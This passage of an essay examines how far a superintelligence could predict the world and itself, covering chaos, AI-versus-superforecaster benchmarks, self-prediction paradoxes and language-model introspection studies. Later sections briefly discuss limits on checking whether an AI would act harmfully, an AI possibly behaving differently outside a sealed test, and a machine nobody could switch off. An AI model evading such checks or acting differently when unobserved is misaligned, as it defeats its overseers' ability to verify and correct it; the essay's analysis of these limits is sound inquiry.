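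One of his reasons is that the size of the birth canal, the brain's need for energy and the speed of nerve signals all limit human intelligence. It would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level these limits allow. When people imagine a possible future, they typically manage about three causes and six steps, while computer models can handle thousands of variables.

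Sotala also noted that how predictable a subject is depends on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a proper theory. Much of the data a machine would need already exists. Software that looks only at what people "like" on Facebook can describe their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends can. He granted that some subjects, such as physics, would probably need new experiments.

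In an early draft, Sotala claimed that in practice the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do. In the abstract of his revised manuscript, he claims only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence, which is easier to defend.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that arguments from chaos often prove too much. If chaos made planning useless, it would make human planning useless too, but people plan quite well. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than people, one would have to show that people have already found most of what is predictable. A reader of Heninger and Johnson similarly objected that a superintelligence could be far from omniscient and still far ahead of people.

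AI Impacts uses three games to distinguish the possibilities. People already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, they are far from perfect at chess, and nobody can predict the path of a pinball for long. Sotala's reply works well for subjects like chess, but less well for those like pinball, where even an enormous advantage in precision lets you predict only a few more bounces. Most of the important questions about the future probably resemble both chess and pinball, and nobody has measured how much they resemble each.

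A short horizon also limits a predictor less if it can keep taking new measurements. A forecaster who can see only 10 days ahead but measures the weather again every morning always has a forecast for the next 10 days. Sotala thinks an AI system could work like this, responding better and faster to each surprise instead of following a grand plan that covers every possibility. This helps with decisions that can wait, but not with deciding today whether to build a machine that nobody could switch off later.

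### What remains predictable

Chaos usually makes the details of a forecast unreliable before it affects the averages. We can predict that London will probably be warmer in July than in January three years from now, but not whether it will rain there on a particular day. If rain falls on 30% of days at that time of year, and the day is too far ahead for current conditions to help predict its weather, even a superintelligence can do no better than give rain a 30% chance.

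Heninger and Johnson describe two situations in which even the averages are hard to forecast. In one, the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time. In the other, the system can settle into several quite different patterns, depending on how it started. Some regularities may survive even then, and a superintelligence might find ones that people have missed. A world with superintelligence could easily present both difficulties, and there is no past record of such a world from which to take an average.

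### Brains and societies

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence on whether people are chaotic. The answer varies with scale, and the evidence is strongest for small groups of nerve cells. In one experiment on guinea pigs, errors in predicting the activity of a network of brain cells would have doubled about every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, measuring the cells a million times more precisely would extend a forecast by only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

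Activity in the same neural tissue can be orderly or chaotic, depending on the stimulus. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. At faster rates, the response repeats only every two flashes, then every four, and above 15 flashes a second it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but becomes regular and rhythmic when the animal meets a smell it has learned.

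The clearest evidence of chaos in the brain as a whole comes from epileptic seizures, during which errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic, because recordings from outside the skull pick up millions of cells at once and chaos can look much like noise. No one knows whether the brain magnifies uncertainty all the way from atoms to behaviour. If cells at some level in between average out small disturbances, the uncertainty inside atoms does not affect a person's decisions.

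AI Impacts concludes that nobody could ever completely predict a human brain. That seems likely, but few useful forecasts need so much detail. A colleague can predict that you will come to work on Monday without knowing what any of your neurons will do, because habits, contracts and alarm clocks mean that small differences in how you wake up rarely change whether you go.

Less is known about chaos in societies. Traffic can flow chaotically, and there is some evidence of chaos in financial markets, though AI Impacts is sceptical of it. Historians disagree about how much one person can change history. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, think that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would surely have been very different, though nobody can know how.

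But some features of society change slowly enough to forecast for decades. In Tetlock's study, specialists' forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons still did well after 25 years, although forecasts of borders got worse much faster. No one has measured a reliable error growth rate for a whole society, and there may be no single rate to measure, so we cannot use the horizon formula to calculate how many years ahead a superintelligence could forecast human affairs.

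## How much better than people a machine forecaster can be

Nobody can calculate how predictable human affairs are, but comparing forecasts by people and machines gives some evidence. If machines come to forecast world events far better than the best people do, people must have been missing a lot that could be predicted. If machines catch up with the best people and then stop improving, people may already be near the limit of what can be predicted. During 2026, AI systems seem to have caught up with the best people on short-range questions, but it is unclear how much more they can improve.

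### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a regular test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", which the institute takes from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because many of them require judgement about one-off events, while looking up a lot of figures helps with dataset questions.

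Superforecasters last took part in July 2024, and the latest AI systems have answered none of the same questions. Plain Brier scores (where lower is better) would favour whoever got the easier questions, so the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, explains how this works for market questions on the main leaderboard:

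adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

The market's score comes from its price on the day the forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that now have answers, the 39 superforecasters scored 0.083 as a group and the market scored 0.100. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.017, and a negative score means they beat the market.

This adjustment is fair only if beating the market is equally hard on easy and difficult questions. Dominus found that forecasters in general do better against the market when the market is unsure, but correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by less than 0.001.

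In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

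"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Researchers usually want it below 5% before they conclude that a difference is real. With so few human answers, a real difference could easily go unnoticed. The institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

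Even so, progress has been quick. In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best language models still did significantly worse than a group of experts. That November, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed to match superforecasters on ForecastBench, but its creators had tested their system on questions whose answers were already known, and information from after the event can leak into such tests. A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* still found superforecasters ahead. It projected that AI systems would catch up in November 2026, about four months later than the institute's own announcement.

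### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the result. It has an interest in doing so, but several of its points are sound. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Experiments from the Good Judgment Project found that teams consistently beat individuals.

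The comparison also gives the humans an advantage. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the human score is the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than any one member. A single language model lacks this advantage, but Cassi's system has it because it combines several models.

Luck can also affect the rankings. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a superforecaster who warned that with so many AI systems taking the test, one would eventually pass by chance. Early rankings can reverse. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026 on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, but by April only one did. By July, 17 AI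 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, which would be harder to attribute to luck.

Good Judgment's most interesting objection is that an AI system might simply copy the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, matched those prices almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.994). The superforecasters saw prices too. To find out what anyone added, Dominus worked out how well a pure copier would do on the benchmark's index, which is

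100 × (1 − √B)

where *B* is the Brier score after the difficulty adjustment and a rescaling. Higher is better, and always answering 50% would score about 50.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The institute's own basic AI models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
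| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Most AI systems would have been more accurate if they had copied the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters do beat the market if each is tested alone, and testing them alone is reasonable because other people had singled them out beforehand. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) also found that leading AI systems did not significantly beat market prices on past questions, although Murphy's own system did.

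Murphy also let a version of the system search for information from after the forecast date, and its index on market questions rose from 77 to 91. He calls the higher score a rough upper bound. But that score mainly measures how well the system finds answers that already exist, and some of those answers may have been impossible to predict beforehand.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI system only matched the market, because it relied heavily on market prices, whereas superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters gave it a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but their score was only slightly better than the market's. A market at 92% would get a Brier score of about 0.006, compared with a perfect 0 for the superforecasters.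 If there had been no cut, they would have scored 1, the worst possible.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until its results are out, claims that machines match superforecasters on ForecastBench depend on the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts. Good Judgment would prefer an open contest where decision-makers choose the questions and forecasters can update their answers.

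### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament in which people and machines compete directly, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, Hindustan Times reported. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning AI in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the entries of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

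This avoids the problem of an old human baseline, since everyone answered the same questions over the same four months. But the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. In his newsletter Telling the Future (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen compared such tournaments to exhibition matches because they are less stringent than a head-to-head contest. He wrote this before the cup had finished, when AIs already held five of the top ten places. A year earlier he had thought AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks it is close.

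Metaculus has also run contests between its professional forecasters and teams of AIs. Good Judgment notes that the professionals won all of them by a large margin. But the four contests that Metaculus had published by May 2026 took place between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and AI systems have improved a lot since then.

Some people have tested AI forecasts with money. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Luck could produce a gain that large, because it takes only about 16 doublings. If a million people each made 16 double-or-nothing bets at even odds, about 15 of them would win every time. The start-up FutureSearch has gained 6% on $100,000 since June. A modest gain spread over many bets can be better evidence of skill than a single huge one.

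### The case for a low ceiling

Even if AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters, they may have little room left to improve. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models. Markets ought to be hard to beat, because anyone with a better forecast can profit by correcting the price.

For American football, the simple model needed only the two teams' recent records. It put the home team's chance of winning at

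0.58 + (A − B)/2

where 0.58 is the share of games that home teams win, *A* is the fraction of its last 16 games that the home team won, and *B* is the same fraction for the visitors. A home team with 12 wins in 16 that plays a team with 8 wins therefore has about a 70% chance. The model ignores injuries, weather and everything else that gamblers study. When the researchers used these methods to predict the points difference, the results were:

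| Method | Typical error in predicted points difference |
|---|---|
| Assume an average home advantage in every game | 14.5 points |
| Add the teams' recent records | 13.7 points |
| Betting markets | 13.3 points |

The markets were only 3% better than the simple model. For opening-weekend box-office revenue, the market was 6% better than a model that used the number of screens and web searches for the film. Goel and colleagues concluded that extra information quickly stops helping and that there may be severe limits to prediction.

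The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested how predictable people's lives are. It used a long-running survey of more than 4,000 American families whose children were born around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each family, up to the child's ninth birthday, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The best predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in grades and much less for outcomes such as eviction, and were barely better than those of a model with four variables.

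Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why, and published their conclusions in 2024. Some causes were events that happened after the last survey, and others were things the survey had never asked about or had measured badly. The sample was also too small for the models to learn complicated patterns. A superintelligence with the same data would face much the same limits. If it could interview every family and follow them week by week, it would probably do better, but it still could not know about an accident that had yet to happen.

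In these studies, the more sophisticated methods people tried predicted little better than simple ones. The studies don't rule out better forecasts, because the markets and the simple models may have missed the same things.

### Scott Alexander's three estimates

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 study, has used it to argue that AI forecasters will level off near the best humans. The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees, and in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he gave a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best humans.

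Alexander points out that "only 3%" can be misleading. Knowing the strength of the two football teams reduced the typical error by 0.8 points, and using the market reduced it by another 0.4, which increased the improvement by half. Sports leagues also try to keep results uncertain, with salary caps for example, because people lose interest when the winner is obvious. World politics has more easy questions. On Metaculus, professional forecasters beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, while the football markets beat it by only 0.04.

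Goel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They checked games between strong and weak teams separately, and the market's typical error was still only slightly smaller than the simple model's, at 13.0 points compared with 13.5.

Alexander then tried to estimate the ceiling. He used a scale based on Metaculus results, on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster would score 100. He made three different guesses about how far the best possible AI could get ahead of people:

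- Its lead could equal the lead of prediction markets over simple models. It would then score 56.
- It could beat Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters. That gives 65.
- Top forecasters could be as far from perfect play as top chess players are. Chess engines can now give the best humans an advantage of about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. That is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he tripled Samotsvety's lead over professional forecasters and got 85.

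He asked what probability each AI would assign, on average, to events that the market gave a 50% chance and that then happened. The answers were 54%, 56% and 62%.

An average of 54% sounds hardly better than a shrug, but the AI would not say 54% every time. Suppose it says 64% for half of these events and 36% for the rest, and is well calibrated. Among the events that happen, it will have said 64% for 64 in every 100 and 36% for the other 36, so its average is

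0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.54

Its expected Brier score would be about 0.23, compared with 0.25 for the market. On the same assumptions, an average of 56% would give a score of 0.22, and an average of 62% would give 0.19. Even under the most optimistic estimate, most of the uncertainty remains on questions where the market is evenly split.

The estimates are very rough. Alexander calls some of his figures napkin maths and admits that he relied on AI for parts of it. Samotsvety's score might be anywhere from 40 to 50, so its lead over the professionals could be anywhere from 5 to 15 points, and tripling the lead triples that uncertainty. There is also no reason why the gap in chess should match the gap in forecasting. Alexander says the true figure could be totally different if AI is much better or worse than past advances. The calculation is useful mainly because it shifts the debate from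 whether a limit exists to where it is.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a firmer prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They meant particularly teams of people, especially those with simple automated tools. They argued that such events have a high "irreducible error", the error that comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already close to that limit. They acknowledged that the prediction needed some care, because it was unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration.

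Nobody has refuted this yet. In the July ForecastBench results, AI matched people who had worked mostly alone, on a mixture of subjects. AI beat the human entrants in the Metaculus Cup, but they were not a trained team forecasting geopolitics. A fair test would pit the best AI systems against teams of superforecasters on several hundred political questions, with both sides free to update their forecasts.

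Still, the evidence has moved against Narayanan and Kapoor. Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind. If AI systems were far behind people when they began to improve, they may match people only briefly before passing them. Staying near human level for several years would support Narayanan and Kapoor, but AI systems have been there for only months.

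Both sides could also agree on the numbers and still disagree about what "meaningfully" means. Alexander would be excited by an AI that moved market forecasts 4 percentage points in the right direction. Goel and colleagues doubted that gains of a few per cent would matter to most businesses or governments, because a forecast is only one part of a decision and the other parts have errors too. But the same gain would matter a great deal to a trader who makes thousands of bets.

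### What-if questions

Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they did something. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a recession if the opposition wins the next election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's researchers told Alexander that the systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters. The researchers are preparing a better test.

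Conditional forecasts are slow to check because researchers can score them only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, they need about a thousand questions to get a hundred they can score.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not reveal what causes what. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if it is bad and 20% of the time if it is good. A bad economy has a 90% chance of being bad the next year too, a good one has a 10% chance of turning bad, and it makes no difference who wins. The chance of a bad economy after an opposition victory is then

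0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

After a government victory it is 0.26. Voters who saw only these two correct forecasts might think the opposition harms the economy, when in this example the opposition has no effect on it.

The remedy is to compare cases that started out the same, in this example with the same economy before the election. An AI system could do this for many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The system would have to include the right factors, and it might fail to identify them.

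Nobody can rerun an election to check the answer to a causal question, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see the range of results. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the method could at least show whether AI systems are much worse at causal questions than at ordinary ones.

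### Forecasts over decades

There is little evidence on whether people or AI systems forecast better over periods of years. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and today's AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked their forecasts over decades. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. Researchers could test long-range forecasting by training an AI only on texts from before 1990, for example, and asking it about 2015. But that AI would have far less to learn from than today's systems, and a single accidental mention of a later event in its training texts could spoil the test.

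## Whether a predictor can foresee its own behaviour

An AI could forecast wars and elections better than anyone and still have trouble forecasting itself. A simple example is a box with a green light and a red light that, when told which light it will flash, flashes the other one. Ismael calls this a counterpredictive device, and a programmer could write one in a few lines of code.

Let f(x) be the colour the box flashes after it receives the prediction x, so that f(green) = red and f(red) = green. A correct prediction would need f(x) = x, which neither colour satisfies. Making the predictor faster would not change this. Knowing every detail of the wiring would not help either, because the prediction is one of the causes of the flash. The predictor would need to know its own prediction to work out the flash, but it has to work out the flash before it can settle on a prediction.

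The predictor can solve the problem by keeping its prediction secret from the box. If a colleague feeds the box the word "green", the predictor can write "red" on a piece of paper and be right every time.

Stating a probability instead of a color doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the box flashes red whenever the stated probability of green is 50% or more, and flashes green otherwise. A forecast of *p* for green then gets a Brier score of p² if *p* is at least 0.5, and (1 − p)² if it is lower. Neither score can be below 0.25, so no forecast does better than 50%, even though the box is deterministic.

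An agent that can act on its own forecasts can be a counterpredictive device too. Suppose a superintelligence forecasts that it will choose plan A, and remembers the forecast when it chooses. If it wants to prove the forecast wrong, it can choose plan B.

Few agents would want to make their own predictions false, and most decisions are closer to the opposite case, where a prediction makes itself true. If you ask a machine "What answer is about to appear on your screen?", whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael thinks decisions work in a similar way. Other people may struggle to predict what you will choose for lunch, but you can settle the question by choosing. This is the difference between saying "I'm going for a walk", which expresses an intention, and "I'm going to be sick", which is only a prediction.

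An agent gets this kind of self-knowledge only when it decides. Someone who waits to see what she will decide may never find out. Decisions also don't always lead to actions. For example, people often resolve to exercise more but don't follow through.

### The debate since 1950

Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that even a machine governed by Newton's laws could not predict all of its own future states. One physical obstacle is that the machine changes its state by recording it, so the record is always slightly out of date. Similarly, a diarist who tried to describe everything she did, including writing the diary, would always have more to describe.

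The other obstacle is logical. In a preprint about free will, Takács traces it to Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Popper thought a calculating machine would similarly be unable to answer some questions about its own future in advance.

These obstacles rule out a complete forecast, but most useful forecasts are incomplete. A laptop forecasts its own state when it estimates that it has two hours of battery left, and making the estimate uses too little power to change the answer much.

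In 1960 the brain researcher Donald MacKay argued that you would never be bound to accept a complete forecast of your own choice. Suppose a scientist has a complete description of your brain and works out that you will choose tea. If you hear this and believe it, your brain changes, so the calculation is out of date. The scientist could look instead for a description that will be accurate if you believe it. But that description includes your believing it, so it will be inaccurate if you don't, and you would make no mistake by rejecting it. MacKay's argument is weaker against simple forecasts. If you hate coffee, a forecast that you will choose tea may come true whether you believe it or not.

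In both cases, the subject hears the forecast. The philosopher Michael Scriven tried to show, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), that secrecy would not always help. He imagined a person who meets three conditions:

- She chooses rationally between at least two options and is able to take any of them.
- She values surprising the predictor more than she values getting her favourite option instead of her least favourite.
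- She knows all the information the predictor uses, and has time to work out what follows from it.

Suppose the predictor's information implies that the chooser will choose A. The chooser can work this out too, so she chooses something else. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none. Scriven thought this was worse for the predictor than having to keep a prediction secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

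She could also try to surprise the predictor by choosing at random. That would work half the time with two options and nine times in ten with ten options. If she could work out the prediction, she would succeed every time.

Scriven accepted that a predictor could succeed by using information the person didn't know it had. He also thought scientists could still explain her choice afterwards.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that the argument has a hidden premise. The predictor has to work out what the person will do, including her calculations. She has to work out what the predictor will conclude, including its calculations. Scriven assumed that both could finish. But suppose each has to do at least one more step than the other. If the predictor does *P* steps and the person does *S*, both can finish only if

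P ≥ S + 1 and S ≥ P + 1

and no pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. If the predictor has enough computing power to finish, it succeeds. If the person has enough, she escapes. For any predictor there could be a person able to escape it, but it doesn't follow that anyone could escape every possible predictor, which is what Scriven wanted to show. Letting both calculate for as long as they liked would not help, because neither would ever stop.

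I. J. Good, the statistician who in 1965 had described how machines might cause an intelligence explosion, took up the subject in his 1971 paper *Free Will and Speed of Computation*. Speed matters in Scriven's version because the predictor and the subject are in a race. Ismael's box avoids the race because it is given the prediction and doesn't have to calculate it.

A superintelligence forecasting itself would be both the predictor and the agent being predicted in Scriven's race. Doubling its speed would speed up its forecasts and the thoughts it was trying to forecast equally. It could get ahead only by treating part of itself as separate. For example, it could use most of its hardware to test a small program that will later run a factory.

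Any prediction given to the box turns out wrong, but philosophers still disagree about what the puzzle means for determinism. Some have used it to argue that a deterministic universe leaves room for free will, while *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that it has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable.

### Programs that predict programs

Alan Turing had used a similar trick in 1936 to prove a result about computers. The halting problem asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. The proof that no program can always answer correctly is short:

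1. Suppose a program H can always tell whether any program will stop on any input.
2. Write a program D that takes the code of another program as its input. D uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own code.
3. If H answers "stops", D runs forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now give D its own code. Whatever H answers about D, D does the opposite, so H is wrong.

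D is a counterpredictive device made of software. The proof assumes that programs can use unlimited memory, but a real computer with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it gets no new input and runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. An outside computer could in principle settle the question by counting steps. But for a machine with just 100 bits of memory, enough to store about 12 characters of text, the count could take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

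The trick also works when the predictor has a time limit. Suppose a predictor needs at most a million steps to say whether a program will output "yes" or "no". Someone could write a program that runs this predictor on the program's own code and outputs the opposite of the prediction. The predictor is wrong about that program, but an observer with a few million steps could run the program and see its output. An observer with enough time can predict any program that finishes, but no fixed time limit is enough for all of them.

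Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program's behaviour, as opposed to its code, has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. One such property is printing the word "attack". Given any program P, an engineer can write a second program that runs P without showing its output and then prints "attack". The second program prints the word only if P stops. A perfect checker for "attack" would therefore solve the halting problem, so there cannot be one.

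Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a similar claim about checking whether an AI would ever act harmfully, but they based it on an intuition about deliberation. Rice's theorem gives a firmer result, but only about a checker that has to work on every possible program. Engineers need to check only the programs they intend to use. They can also choose to build programs that are easy to check, and refuse to run any that the checker can't prove safe. Nobody knows whether a useful superintelligence could be built that way.

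A program can also be hard to predict even when we know it will stop. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the quickest way to find its result is to go through its steps. A light that cycles through green, amber and red is reducible. You can find its colour after a million changes by dividing a million by three. The remainder is 1, so a light that started on green will be amber. Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, but the pattern looks random, and the obvious way to find the millionth row is to work out all the rows before it.

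If a superintelligence's decisions were irreducible, it could not know them in detail any sooner than it could make them. The physicist Seth Lloyd has argued that people feel free because they have this same limitation. Ismael objects that a shortcut would not remove the feeling, because someone who could quickly work out what they were going to decide could still take the result into account and do something else.

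### Wolpert's theorems

The results about programs might not apply to a machine that could do things no ordinary computer can, but David Wolpert's theorems would. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), Wolpert showed that machines for observing, predicting and remembering share a mathematical structure, and he called anything with that structure an inference device. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simpler version.

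A device has a setup *X*, which includes the question somebody asks it, and a conclusion *Y*, which is "yes" or "no". Let *u* be a complete history of the universe, and let Γ(u) be some fact about it, such as whether the sky over London is cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value *g* of that fact, there is a setup *x* such that

whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) is "yes" exactly when Γ(u) = g

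For each possible value of the fact, someone can set up the device so that it is certain to answer correctly whether the fact has that value.

Wolpert proves that every device fails to infer something. For example, no device can correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer is not "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer is "no". The proof holds even in a finite, deterministic universe with no chaos and unlimited computing power, and even if the device answers after the event it is asked about. Adding a second device to infer what the first cannot doesn't remove the limit, because the two together form a larger device that also fails to infer something.

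The other theorem concerns two devices, which Wolpert calls Bob and Alice. Somebody asks Bob whether Alice will answer "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob will answer "no". Suppose both are always right:

- If Bob answers "yes", Alice must answer "yes", which means that Bob answers "no".
- If Bob answers "no", Alice must answer "no", which means that Bob answers "yes".

Both cases are contradictory, so two such devices cannot both be guaranteed to infer each other's answers. The theorem assumes that people can set up each device however they like, regardless of how they set up the other. One device can still infer the other, and in a group of such devices, at most one can infer all the rest.

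This means that two rival superintelligences could not both predict each other perfectly, though each could still predict the other correctly most of the time.

### What the theorems leave open

These results are easy to overstate, because each one rules out something very specific:

| Result | What it rules out | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpredictive device | A correct prediction that the device receives before it acts | A correct prediction that it never receives |
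| Halting problem | One program that can tell whether any program will stop | Correct answers about many programs |
| Rice's theorem | One perfect checker of behaviour for all programs | Proofs about particular programs, and checkers that sometimes answer "don't know" |
| Irreducibility | A shortcut to the exact result | Running a copy on a faster machine, or forecasting broad features |
| Wolpert, one device | Certainty about every question | Certainty about many questions, and another device that covers the gap |
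| Wolpert, two devices | Certainty in both directions | Certainty in one direction, or good forecasts in both |

None of these results limits how often a predictor can be right about itself on ordinary questions. Predictors can also account for the effects of their own predictions. Wolpert points out that control engineers do this routinely, and some forecasts come true even after everyone has reacted to them.

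An outside observer with more resources can escape many of the limits on self-prediction, but people would have fewer resources than a superintelligence. They might still run a copy of it in a sealed test before letting the original act, but they would then have to judge whether the original would behave the same way outside the test. A second, more powerful superintelligence could predict the first one better, but somebody would then have to predict the second one's behaviour.

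### Do language models know what they will do?

Theory does not determine how accurate self-prediction can be, so researchers have tried to measure it in language models. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has access to facts about itself that an outsider lacks. They gave models prompts such as "Near the summits of Mount" and asked what the second letter of their response would be. A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". Other questions asked whether a model would reply with an even number, or choose the option that earned more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

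Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a different model on the same behaviour. They tested both on kinds of prompt that neither had seen in this training:

| Whose behaviour | Predicted by Llama 70B | Predicted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B's | 48.5% correct | 31.8% correct |
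| GPT-4o's | 36.6% correct | 49.4% correct |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could, and extra training examples did not close the gap. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, it predicted its new behaviour correctly 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it on questions about the change.

The advantage disappeared on harder questions, such as how long a model's response would be or what it would name the main character of a story. On these, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own answer internally and then report a feature of it. That would explain the failures, because a model can't fit a whole story into the computation that produces one word. It would also fit the idea of irreducibility, since the model would be predicting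 its answer by doing most of the computation needed to produce it.

Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user, a question with more practical importance. Llama's predictions were right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o's were right 76.5% of the time.

### Attempts to find the effect again

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that comparing two different models can mislead, because differences in their training could make one better at predicting itself without any access to its own inner workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, describes a finding that supports this objection: models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and this pattern accounts for how well a model predicts itself, since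 no other model is more similar to it. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than others, but not that they do it by observing their own thinking.

It may not matter to a forecaster how the model predicts its own behaviour, as long as the predictions are accurate. But if they are accurate because the predictor resembles its subject, a close copy could predict the model equally well.

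Later experiments have produced conflicting evidence about whether the advantage exists. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about their own behaviour and on claims about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. However, the study did not exactly repeat the 2024 experiment, and its models may have been too small to show the advantage, since Binder and colleagues also found almost no effect in their weakest model, GPT-3.5. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger.

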